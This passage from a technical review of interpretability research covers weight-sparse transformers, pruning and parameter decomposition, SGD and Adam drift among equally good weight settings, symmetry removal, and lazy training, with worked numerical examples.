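Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Stories don't follow this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

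Pruning can produce such results because the parts of a network often cancel each other out. If three nodes add 5, −5 and 1 to the score for a word, the full network's score is 1. Deleting the second node raises the score to 6, and deleting the first lowers it to −4. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find a set of deletions that gives almost any answer, even one the full network never computes.

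Another test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned the network using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender, and the full network was right on 81% of those sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits almost always failed on the same-gender sentences, so they had missed the method the network was using.

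Drori concludes that the pruning method caused the problems and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may have given more faithful ones. Some of the original findings, such as the full network's failures on long lists, don't depend on pruning alone, but the 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on it and needs to be measured again with a method that rejects misleading circuits.

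### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, changed one weight and left the rest of the network intact instead of pruning it. They asked whether a short description could capture when that weight matters, across all the kinds of text the network was trained on.

The procedure sets a weight to zero and records how much the network's prediction changes at each token. It collects the places where the prediction changes most, with up to eight tokens of context on either side, and gives them to a language model, which writes a short Python function that should return "true" wherever the weight matters. One function returns "true" at the words "import" and "from". The procedure generates 100 candidate functions for each weight and keeps the best.

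To score a function, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the function returns "true", and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the function is true brings the loss down to 2.001. Recovery is then 0.9. If restoring the weight only where the function is false brings the loss down to 2.009, recovery is 0.1. A good description has a high first recovery and a low second one. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the second, which is 0.9 here. The passing mark is 0.75. A function that is true for more than half of all tokens doesn't count, since it could pass by being too general.

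A function might also pass by fitting chance patterns in the text given to the language model. The researchers therefore tested each function on new text, then applied a stricter "robust" test that required a reliably high average over ten more samples. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

| Network | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
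| Drori's story model, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's story model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The study's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for the sparse networks, which matches the "new text" column. The full paper's abstract gives 12% to 31%, which matches no column.

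Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a dataset. Weights in sparse networks tend to have larger effects, which could make them easier to describe, but the gap remained among weights with similar effects. The percentages are less certain, because changing the language model that wrote the functions moved some of them by up to about 30 points. The order of the four networks stayed the same.

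Even in the best network, 85% of the non-zero weights have no robust description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of the network's weights are zero and so need no explanation. That is true, but in a network with 99% zeros, 99% of the weights would need no explanation even if nobody could explain the non-zero weights, which do all the computation.

Some of the unexplained weights may have clear roles that a short function of nearby tokens can't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, which isn't enough to tell whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. When the function could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

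The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does, but they can still reveal things that activations don't. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is active on words like "said" and "whispered", so its activations make it look like a detector of speech verbs. Its input weights suggest a more complicated role. Some raise its activation for speech verbs, some lower it for verbs of thinking such as "believed", and others respond to commas and full stops. However, not all of the descriptions of these weights reached the passing mark.

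### Short connections, assigned places and repeatable features

Sparsity limits how many connections a network has, but a trainer can also influence which neurons they join. In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and makes long connections more expensive than short ones. The penalty is

λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons i and j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects them.

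One example is a network that computes |x| and |y| separately, with two neurons for each and all weights equal to 1 or −1. Its four neurons are in a row at positions 1 to 4. The input and output for x are level with position 1, and those for y are level with position 4. If the x neurons are at positions 1 and 2 and the y neurons at 3 and 4, the eight connections span a total sideways distance of 4. If the x and y neurons alternate, the total is 8. Weight decay gives both arrangements the same penalty, but the length penalty is lower for the first, which has two visible modules.

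Gradient descent can't easily get from one arrangement of neurons to another, because it would have to pass through networks that give wrong answers. Modular training therefore also swaps neurons along with their weights. Because of permutation symmetry, a swap shortens the connections without changing the network's output. The result shows which neurons work together, though a person still has to work out what each module does.

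Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the trainer decide where the network learns something. The trainer sorts the training examples into groups and chooses which weights each group's gradients can update. All the weights still contribute to the output.

In the |x| network, for example, the trainer could let positive inputs update only the first neuron and negative inputs only the second. This settles which neuron handles which sign, a choice that weight decay leaves open. The starting weights still matter, because if the second neuron begins with a positive input weight, it is off for every negative input and never learns. When routing works, the trainer knows which weights to remove to take away a skill, though not how those weights produce it. The trainer also has to know which examples involve the skill, and unlabelled examples may teach some of it to other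 weights.

Penalties on weights can also make interpretability tools more consistent. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites another network's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long learned list. Two autoencoders trained from different random starts often learn different lists, which makes it hard to know whether a feature reflects the network or the tool. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small L2 penalty on the autoencoder's weights increased the share of features that three random starts had in common, and roughly doubled how often researchers could use a feature to steer the language model's output. The features' average interpretability score hardly changed.

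These methods all act on weights. Other researchers restrict activations, which can make neurons readable while leaving their connections hard to trace. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from examples, then used it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense network with a similar loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the weights in this network are not sparse, so knowing what two neurons respond to doesn't make it easy to trace how one affects the other.

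### Complexity that moves elsewhere

A network can satisfy a penalty by moving its complexity somewhere the penalty doesn't cover. Korznikov and colleagues cite an earlier method that reduced neurons' average activity. Its inventors warned that it could hide neurons that have several unrelated roles instead of eliminating them.

In a weight-sparse network, some of the complexity can be in the size of each activation. The bracket circuit stores the depth of a list in the strength of a single channel, so knowing that the channel is on isn't enough to tell the depth. Gao and colleagues tested how common this is by restricting each activation in a circuit to two values. The results were noisy, but networks with fewer non-zero weights generally lost more performance, even though their circuits were smaller. Each connection may have to carry more information when there are fewer of them.

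Gao and colleagues also deliberately left one part of the network dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. The vocabulary has about 2,000 tokens, so the table has roughly 4 million entries. Without it, the sparse weights would have to memorise which tokens commonly follow each other. The table doesn't make the network harder to read, because anyone can look up what an entry does.

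The circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes, which also have other functions. Training on more text improved the networks' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so networks may become harder to read as they learn more.

When Gao and colleagues added neurons to their networks but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the networks predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. A wider network has more neurons in which to represent each concept and fewer connections per neuron. Using fewer non-zero weights at a fixed width also made the circuits smaller, but it made the predictions worse.

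### The cost of sparse training

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units designed for this, but only about 60 trillion in the more flexible units that can skip scattered zeros. Training also has to calculate gradients for the weights that are currently zero, because some of them may need to become nonzero again.

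Better software could narrow the gap between sparse and dense networks, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it ever to close, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a readable model from scratch a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. A year after the original experiments, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls it a challenge to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

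One response is to use a sparse network to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense network, together with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse network's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used networks of only four layers, but they suggest that a readable network can sometimes show where to intervene in an unreadable one. The method could be limited to a narrow subject such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything a model does.

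Another response is to make only part of a network sparse, after ordinary training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to do this for attention without making the network's predictions worse. The method avoids training a network from scratch, but it leaves the MLP layers unchanged.

Ordinary networks may need less help than this to be readable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the computations of ordinary language models can be described about as sparsely using MLP neurons as using sparse autoencoder features. If so, some of the structure that sparse training takes a lot of compute to produce may already exist in dense networks, at least at the level of neurons.

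### Taking ordinary weights apart after training

The main rival to training for readability is to train a network in the usual way and then split its weights into simpler parts. This matrix has no zeros, and none of its entries means much alone:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| To output 2 | 1 | 3 |

The matrix is the sum of two simpler ones. One has 2 in every position, so it sends twice the sum of the inputs to both outputs. The other has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so it sends the difference between the inputs to the two outputs with opposite signs. Only the first contributes to the output when both inputs are 1, because their difference is zero, and only the second contributes when they are 1 and −1, because their sum is zero.

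There are many other ways to split the matrix. If it is split into its two rows, for example, both of these inputs need both parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses this kind of difference to choose between splits. The parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple.

The method tests whether parts are unnecessary for a given input by removing random combinations of them and checking whether the output changes. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test because the effects of two parts might cancel out, as in the misleading circuits that Drori found.

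Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test harder by searching for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied the new method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices that translate tokens into activations and back. The method could use up to 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and processing a token took 205 of them on average. The number of parts used hardly changed in further runs with maximums between half and four times as large. This suggests that the parts reflect something about the model, not just the settings.

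Many of the parts have recognisable roles. In attention layers, a part usually spans several heads, which may explain why researchers have struggled to understand heads one at a time. One pair of parts makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention.

However, the parts that the method selects as necessary for each token leave out a good deal of what the model learned. With all the parts in place, the loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original model's 2.71. With only the necessary parts, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

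The search also found many damaging combinations. After 20 steps, the KL divergence between the altered and original outputs was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every attack, because a thorough search can exploit faint noise in parts that normally do nothing. But they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

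Robustness also affects how simple an explanation looks. For one prompt about closing an angle bracket, a graph of 14 parts gave the right answer when all other parts were removed, but failed completely when the search could choose which of them to restore. For a slightly shorter version of the prompt, a graph that passed the harder test had 162 parts. In announcing the method, the researchers wrote that this casts doubt on small circuits found in other ways.

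As a practical test, the researchers edited one part of the model by hand. They chose a task involving emoticons because the model had parts devoted to them. The part they edited is active at the start of an emoticon, and they changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit in nearby text but more elsewhere.

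Decomposition avoids the extra compute of sparse training and works on an existing model, but it doesn't show what each number is for, which a person can know in a compiled network. A single part of an MLP matrix in this model consists of 3,840 numbers, 768 for one side and 3,072 for the other, and a person can learn only what the part does as a whole. The model is also tiny by current standards.

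Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the parts they divide a network into could also help people follow training as it happens. Researchers could split each weight update into changes that strengthen, weaken or modify existing parts, and changes that create new ones. In a designed network, this would show whether training was adjusting the design or adding something else beside it.

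## Does training choose among equally good sets of weights?

Many settings of a network's weights can have exactly the same loss, and only some of them may be readable. If training has no bias toward any of them, a design that already has the lowest possible loss should stay as it is. This is true of gradient descent on the average loss over all the data, because the gradient is zero at every such setting. But networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches of examples and can keep changing the weights after the loss has stopped falling. SGD could therefore gradually destroy a design without changing the loss.

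Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied this with a task that has an obvious readable answer. The network must return its input unchanged, and it has two layers, each of which adds something to what it receives:

output = (I + W₂)(I + W₁) × input

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. If every weight in W₁ and W₂ is zero, both layers pass the input on, which is what a person would write. But the first layer could also double the input and the second halve it. In general, I + W₁ can be any invertible matrix, as long as I + W₂ is its inverse.

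The training labels are the inputs plus random noise. Because the noise averages to zero, the network still does best by returning the input, but its output then differs from almost every label by the amount of the noise.

### Drift along a curve of perfect solutions

With a single input, the two layers multiply it by two numbers, a and b. The perfect solutions are the pairs with ab = 1, which form a hyperbola. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached this curve and then drifted slowly along it. It settled near a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, depending on the starting weights.

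A single training step shows why. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.5, the input is 1, and the noise makes the label 2. With a step size of 0.01, SGD raises a to 2.01 and b to 0.54. If the noise makes the label 0 instead, a falls to 1.99 and b to 0.46. These changes cancel on average, but a² − b² falls from 3.75 to 3.7485 in both cases. In general, each step multiplies a² − b² by

1 − (2 × step size × error × input)²

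When the steps are small, this factor is never above 1, so the gap between a² and b² can only shrink. The ordinary loss keeps ab close to 1, so a and b end up both near 1 or both near −1. If the inputs and the noise both have variance 1, the gap halves about every 1,700 steps. Without noise, the error would be zero everywhere on the curve and the drift would stop.

The same rule applies to each neuron in the |x| network, with its input weight as a and its output weight as b. If the labels are noisy, SGD gradually turns the rescaled version back into the original design.

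SGD can also move weights away from the values a person chose. Someone who wants 4|x| might keep the input weights at (1, −1) and set the output weights to (4, 4). SGD would move these towards (2, −2) and (2, 2), which compute the same function and are still readable.

### What finite steps add to the loss

For larger networks, Arditi and colleagues use a more general description, which they take from earlier work by Barrett and Dherin and by Ziyin and others. It starts from the fact that a gradient step goes in a straight line, although the gradient changes along the way. Take the loss ½w² and start at w = 1. Following the gradient smoothly for a time of 0.1 would bring w to 0.9048, but a single step of size 0.1 brings it to 0.9. Smooth descent comes much closer to the actual step, at 0.9003, if we add this term to the loss:

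(step size / 4) × (slope of the loss)²

SGD takes each step on a different batch, so the term has to be averaged over batches. The result is what they call the entropic loss:

loss + (step size / 4) × (average squared length of a batch's gradient)

The perfect solutions all have the same loss, and at each one the gradients of different batches average to zero. But each batch still has a nonzero gradient because its labels are noisy, so the added term differs between these solutions. The term is larger when the steps are larger or the batches are smaller.

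In the one-input case, the squared gradient for a single example averages 4(a² + b²). This average is 17 at (2, 0.5) and 8 at (1, 1), the lowest value on the curve.

### The fourth root of the noise

With several inputs, the noise can be stronger in some outputs than in others. Suppose the first layer stretches input i by a factor sᵢ and the second layer shrinks it back. If the inputs all have variance 1, the added term is proportional to

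Σᵢ (sᵢ² + λᵢ / sᵢ²)

where λᵢ is the variance of the noise in output i. The sᵢ² part comes from the second layer's gradients, which grow with the signal that the first layer sends. The λᵢ / sᵢ² part comes from the first layer's gradients, which depend on the errors that pass back through the second layer. Where the noise is strong, a weaker second layer lets less of it through.

The sum is smallest where 2sᵢ − 2λᵢ/sᵢ³ = 0, which gives sᵢ⁴ = λᵢ, so each stretch is the fourth root of the corresponding noise variance. With variances of 1.6 and 0.4, the first layer stretches the two inputs by 1.125 and 0.795, and the second multiplies them by 0.889 and 1.257. The sum is then 3.79, whereas it is 4 if both layers leave the input unchanged. This difference is small, but the loss does not offset it.

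These stretches are the singular values of the first layer's matrix. The added term fixes them, but the layer can still rotate its output if the second layer rotates it back. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the rows of the first matrix are (0.795, −0.562) and (0.795, 0.562). The matrix now has no zeros, so both hidden values mix the two inputs.

An intervention would reveal this change. In the design, raising the first hidden value by 1 raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. In the rotated network, the same increase raises the first output by 0.63 and lowers the second by 0.89. The network still returns its input, but its hidden values no longer have their designed meanings.

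ReLU neurons limit this problem, since rotating their inputs generally changes what they compute. The problem remains in attention heads, where the two matrices used to compare positions can be rotated together without changing the result.

### Weight decay under equal and unequal noise

When the noise is equally strong in every output, all the stretches are 1, and every rotation is as good as the readable answer. Weight decay favours the readable answer because it penalises the weights in W₁ and W₂, which are all zero only when both layers pass the input on unchanged. In the experiments without weight decay, the trained layers were close to rotations but not to the identity. With weight decay, most of them moved close to the identity.

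The exceptions came from runs with large random starting weights. In some of these runs, the first layer ended up flipping one direction and the second layer flipping it back, as in the solution a = b = −1. SGD can't reach the readable answer from there by drifting along the perfect solutions. A network that starts from the design avoids this problem because it is already on the same side as the readable answer.

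When the noise is unequal, weight decay and the added term pull in different directions. For each input, the stretch s settles where this total is smallest:

k(s² + λ/s²) + γ[(s − 1)² + (1/s − 1)²]

Here γ is the strength of weight decay, and k is the step size times the number of inputs, divided by the batch size. The table gives the results for the same two noise variances.

| Weight decay | Stretch where the variance is 1.6 | Stretch where the variance is 0.4 |
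|---|---|---|
| None | 1.125 | 0.795 |
| γ = k | 1.088 | 0.881 |
| γ = 10k | 1.024 | 0.974 |
| Needed for the readable answer | 1 | 1 |

No finite amount of weight decay can produce the result in the last row. In this network, weight decay acts as a penalty on the squared distance from the designed weights, so it can't hold the weights exactly at the design.

### The same function written as a product

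Arditi and colleagues then changed only how the network stores its weights, replacing each matrix W with a product AB and training A and B. The network can still compute exactly the same functions, but SGD now drives W to zero without any weight decay, even when the noise is unequal.

This happens because the gradient for A is multiplied by B, and the gradient for B is multiplied by A. If A and B are both zero, their gradients are zero on every example, however noisy its label is, so the added term is zero. At every other perfect solution, the term is positive because some matrix still receives noisy gradients. With ordinary weights, the term is positive even at the readable answer, so it can be lower at a different solution.

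The effect also appeared in ReLU networks, which the theory doesn't cover. When the researchers trained W directly, the two layers' additions to the signal were 80% to 87% of the size of the input, with one layer largely cancelling the other. When they trained a product instead, the additions were about 0.3% of the size of the input.

This could matter for fine-tuning with LoRA, which also trains a product AB. By the same argument, gradient noise should shrink any part of AB that doesn't lower the loss, so that the frozen design still determines what the network computes. Arditi and colleagues did not test LoRA, and developers rarely train it with plain SGD.

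### How closely trained networks matched

The main test used 16 inputs, with noise variances that differed by up to a factor of 100. The researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size and ran each ten times. They compared the prediction with a matrix that records how the first layer stretches its input, but not how it rotates it. The average error was between 0.5% and 4.8%, while a layer that passed its input on unchanged would have had an error of 58.5%. All the runs started close to such a layer, with small random weights, so SGD moved the weights away from the readable answer.

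Another experiment started training from the readable answer, using two inputs with unequal variances. The predicted stretch now depends on the ratio of the noise variance to the input variance. If the two variances are proportional, the stretches are 1 and training should leave the readable answer unchanged. If the noise is ten times stronger in one output but the inputs vary ten times more in the other, the stretches should be 1.78 and 0.56. SGD matched the theory fairly well in cases like these. It matched less well when the directions of greatest noise and greatest input variation were at 45 degrees to each other, and smaller steps didn't remove the discrepancy.

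Clean labels do not necessarily preserve a design either. If one output's noise has a variance of 0.0001 and the other output is much noisier, the first layer shrinks the clean direction to a tenth and the second multiplies it by ten. If that output has no noise, there is no limit to this rescaling in the theory, and the first layer keeps shrinking while the second keeps growing. In networks of three to five layers, only the first and last layers reflected the unequal noise. The layers between them rotated the signal and scaled it evenly.

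These are small linear networks trained with plain SGD, a constant learning rate and new examples at every step. Arditi and colleagues have not proved that SGD converges to the lowest point of the entropic loss, so their account is supported by its agreement with experiments.

The drift is also slow. Some of the runs lasted 2 million steps. In the one-input example, the gap between a² and b² would take about 17 million steps to halve if the step size were 0.0001 instead of 0.01. This drift would hardly change a design during a short fine-tuning run with plain SGD and small steps.

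For preserving a designed network through training, gradient noise matters as much as the loss. The weights of El-Naggar's clipped bracket network did not change because it made no errors, so no example had a gradient. No network can avoid errors on unpredictable data such as text. Even a golden network for the a-b language can't predict when the a's will stop, so individual strings keep producing gradients.

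### Adam and larger networks

Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain SGD. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved that under certain conditions Adam also drifts along the set of lowest-loss solutions, but not always to the same place as SGD. A weight's curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as that weight moves. When the labels are noisy, SGD reduces the sum of these curvatures, while Adam reduces the sum of their square roots.

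Suppose one solution has curvatures of 4 and 4, and another has 9 and 0. SGD drifts towards the first because its curvatures have the smaller sum (8 rather than 9). Adam drifts towards the second, where one weight has no effect on the loss, because the square roots of its curvatures have the smaller sum (3 rather than 4).

This can produce tidier solutions. In one test, networks had to recover a list of 10,000 coefficients, only 50 of them nonzero. Adam's error on new data dropped suddenly at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually. But Adam did worse than SGD on a task where the right answer was a low-rank matrix.

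For a single neuron, Adam's measure leads to the same balanced weights as SGD's. It doesn't favour the readable answer in the identity task either, because with equal noise all the rotations have the same sum of square roots. The theory also leaves out weight decay, which developers normally use with Adam, and the experiments used small models.

Gradient descent can be biased in this way even without noisy batches, because the errors are large early in training. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studied networks in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, a and b, so a² − b² shrinks by the same kind of factor. In a small regression problem, a learning rate of 0.3 led to a sparser solution than one of 0.4. The paper's analysis shows that larger steps can increase or reduce sparsity, depending on the signs of the early gradients. However, the solutions it compares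 agree only on the training data, so choosing between them changes what the network computes, whereas all of the perfect solutions in the identity task compute the same function.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large networks. Zhao and colleagues write in their survey that the relationship between symmetries, the solutions that training favours and performance on new data is poorly understood, especially in deeper networks and when SGD takes finite steps.

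### Building networks with fewer equivalent solutions

A trainer can change the network so that it has fewer equivalent solutions, rather than predict which one training will reach. In the |x| network, fixing the first neuron's input weight at 1 sets that neuron's scale and rules out the swapped version, because the neuron can no longer handle negative inputs.

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, did this in larger networks. They gave each neuron a different pattern of connections whose random values training couldn't change. To see whether separate runs then agreed, they trained two networks from different random starts and averaged their weights. Averaging two ordinary networks usually produces one that works poorly. For example, the average of the original |x| network and its swapped version has input weights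 of (0, 0), so it returns 0 for every input.

The table shows how much higher the averaged network's loss was than the mean loss of the two networks it came from. The middle column is for ordinary networks after Git Re-Basin, which reorders one network's neurons to match the other's.

| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, neurons matched | With fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
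| Image classifier, eight times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Graph network | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Fixing weights worked better than matching neurons afterwards. It also made the weights easier for another network to interpret. A simple network predicted image classifiers' accuracy from their weights, with each classifier's weights given as one long list. The correlation between the predicted and true accuracy rankings was 0.39 for ordinary classifiers and 0.86 for those with fixed weights. Predictions also improved for networks that ignore the order of the neurons, so removing permutations can't fully explain the improvement.

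However, the separately trained networks were often about as far apart in weight space as ordinary ones, even though their neurons had compatible roles. The fixed values were also random, so a person can't infer from agreement between runs what any neuron is for.

A symmetry removed from a network's architecture can also survive in practice. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a symmetry only requires the network to behave the same on the inputs it actually receives. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and each of two neurons can use only one of them. The neurons have different connections, but either can compute what the other computes, so separate training runs may still assign the computations differently. If one input is instead always a tenth of the other, the neuron that uses it needs a weight ten times larger to compute the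 same thing, so training that favours small weights will tend to assign that computation to the other neuron.

The fixed weights need to be large compared with the trained ones to penalize such swaps heavily in general. Lim and colleagues had already found this in practice, and used fixed weights with a typical size of 1 where the trained ones were about 0.03. But Bürgin and colleagues also prove that when the fixed weights dominate, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to its random starting features and can't approximate some functions well. Making runs agree this way therefore limits what the network can learn. This limit may be acceptable with a good design, because the fixed weights could be the designed ones, as in freezing.

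Some symmetries are worth removing for other reasons. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) shows that symmetries can trap a network in states where it does not use helpful features. Its method, syre, removes almost all such states, and the trainer does not need to know which symmetries the network has. The collapse to zero that produced the readable answer in the identity task would be harmful in a network that still had something to learn.

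Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) ran a test on a larger network in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*. They trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together doesn't change its attention scores, so no direction in the space where the head compares tokens has a special meaning. They gave every head a preferred direction by adding a bias to its queries. Training couldn't change this bias, which varied randomly around a fixed average. They added a similar random bias to the values, the information that the head copies between positions.

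The heads learned to use this direction. Tokens whose keys point along it receive more attention, so a person can see what a head emphasises by ranking the vocabulary by how well each token's key aligns with it. In one first-layer head, the top-ranked tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming", and the lowest-ranked were word fragments such as "oll" and "rim". Across the models trained with the researchers' preferred optimiser, the top tokens' alignment averaged 0.73 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 in models without the bias.

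The biases improved the loss with three of the four optimisers tested, but with AdamW, the standard choice for language models, the loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. Each figure is the better of only two runs. The experiment didn't measure drift between equally good solutions, but it does show that training can give a readable role to a direction that would otherwise have been arbitrary.

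## Do nearly equal weights mean the same network inside?

How far a network's weights moved during training doesn't reliably show whether a design survived, though it is probably the first thing people would check. Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so a large move can be harmless. A small move doesn't guarantee that the design survived, because a network with many weights can change its answers while each weight barely moves, and two networks that start out almost identical can end up making different mistakes.

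### Thousands of small changes

Take a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, whose output is the sum of their contributions divided by 100. Suppose that shifting one weight in a neuron by 0.01 changes that neuron's contribution by 0.01. If training shifts one weight in every neuron, always in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by

10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1

If these weights started at about 1 in size, each has changed by 1%, and the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is about 0.99995. Someone looking at a single neuron would not notice the change, but the output has gone from 0 to 1. If the same shifts had random directions, they would mostly cancel out and the output would typically move by only 0.01, even though the altered network would be exactly as far from the original.

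*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) studies this kind of training, called lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear approximation of itself. In that approximation, each weight change has a fixed effect on the output, and the effects add up. This is accurate when the changes are small. For example, if a neuron has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, raising both by 0.01 gives a product of 1.0201, and the linear approximation gives 1.02. Raising both by 1 gives 4, but the approximation gives 3.

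Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had already proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that ordinary networks approach this behaviour as their layers become infinitely wide. The tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed over any limited period of training. Such a network can fit new answers, but it doesn't learn new ways to tell inputs apart.

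Chizat and colleagues showed that the cause is the scale of the output, not the number of weights. For example, suppose a model with one weight outputs α(w² − 1), starts at w = 1 and is trained to output 1. If α is 1, the weight has to reach 1.414, and the slope of w² rises from 2 to 2.83. If α is 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope only rises to 2.01. If the 10,000-neuron network divided its sum by 10,000 instead of 100, each weight would have to move by 1 to have the same effect, and the neurons could change a great deal.

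Under lazy training, a designed network's weights would barely change, and its neurons would keep responding to nearly the same inputs. But whatever it learned would be spread over thousands of tiny weight changes, and a person who read the design would misjudge the network's output.

Chizat and colleagues forced two wide image classifiers into lazy training by multiplying their outputs by 10 million. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, was 61.7% for one classifier and 56.7% for the other, compared with 89.7% and 91.0% after normal training. Even a method that uses random, untrained features had reached 84.2%. The networks that perform well must therefore be learning features, which requires their neurons to change. This is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, where useful features already exist and the weights often stay close to where they started.

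### A difference of one bit

Small differences can also grow during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed, so that repeating the run would give exactly the same network. They then repeated the run with a single first-layer weight moved to the next number the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

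The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. At the end of training, the original network's accuracy was 90.0% and the altered network's was 90.12%.

Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that differed only by a one-bit change of this kind. The networks had similar scores, but on average two of them gave different answers for 10.6% of the test images. Each was wrong about 10% of the time, and two networks can only disagree when at least one is wrong, so the most they could have disagreed on was about 20%. Networks given completely different starting weights disagreed almost equally often, on 10.7% of the images.

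A small language model behaved similarly, with 17.7% disagreement after one-bit changes and 17.3% after completely different starts. In linear models, which have no hidden layer, a one-bit change left all test predictions the same. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured when this sensitivity is greatest. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both on identical batches in the same order, so any later difference had to come from that change.

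To compare the results, they moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measured the loss along the way. Mixing the weights in proportion t gives

(1 − t) × first network + t × second network

for t between 0 and 1. A barrier is the largest amount by which the loss rises above a straight line between the two networks' own losses. If there is no barrier, every mixture of the two works about as well as they do.

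Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the very start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a change about a tenth as large as the network's starting weights had any effect. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks differed in more than the order of their neurons. The matching method may have missed a better order, but the networks' internal activations also differed more when the barriers were higher.

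Summers and Dinneen had found that the start of training was not especially important, since final accuracy varied nearly as much when random differences entered after 50 of the 500 passes through the data as when they were present from the start. But they let the randomness continue until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else fixed. Evidently, continual small disturbances can make two networks diverge at a stage when a single disturbance no longer does.

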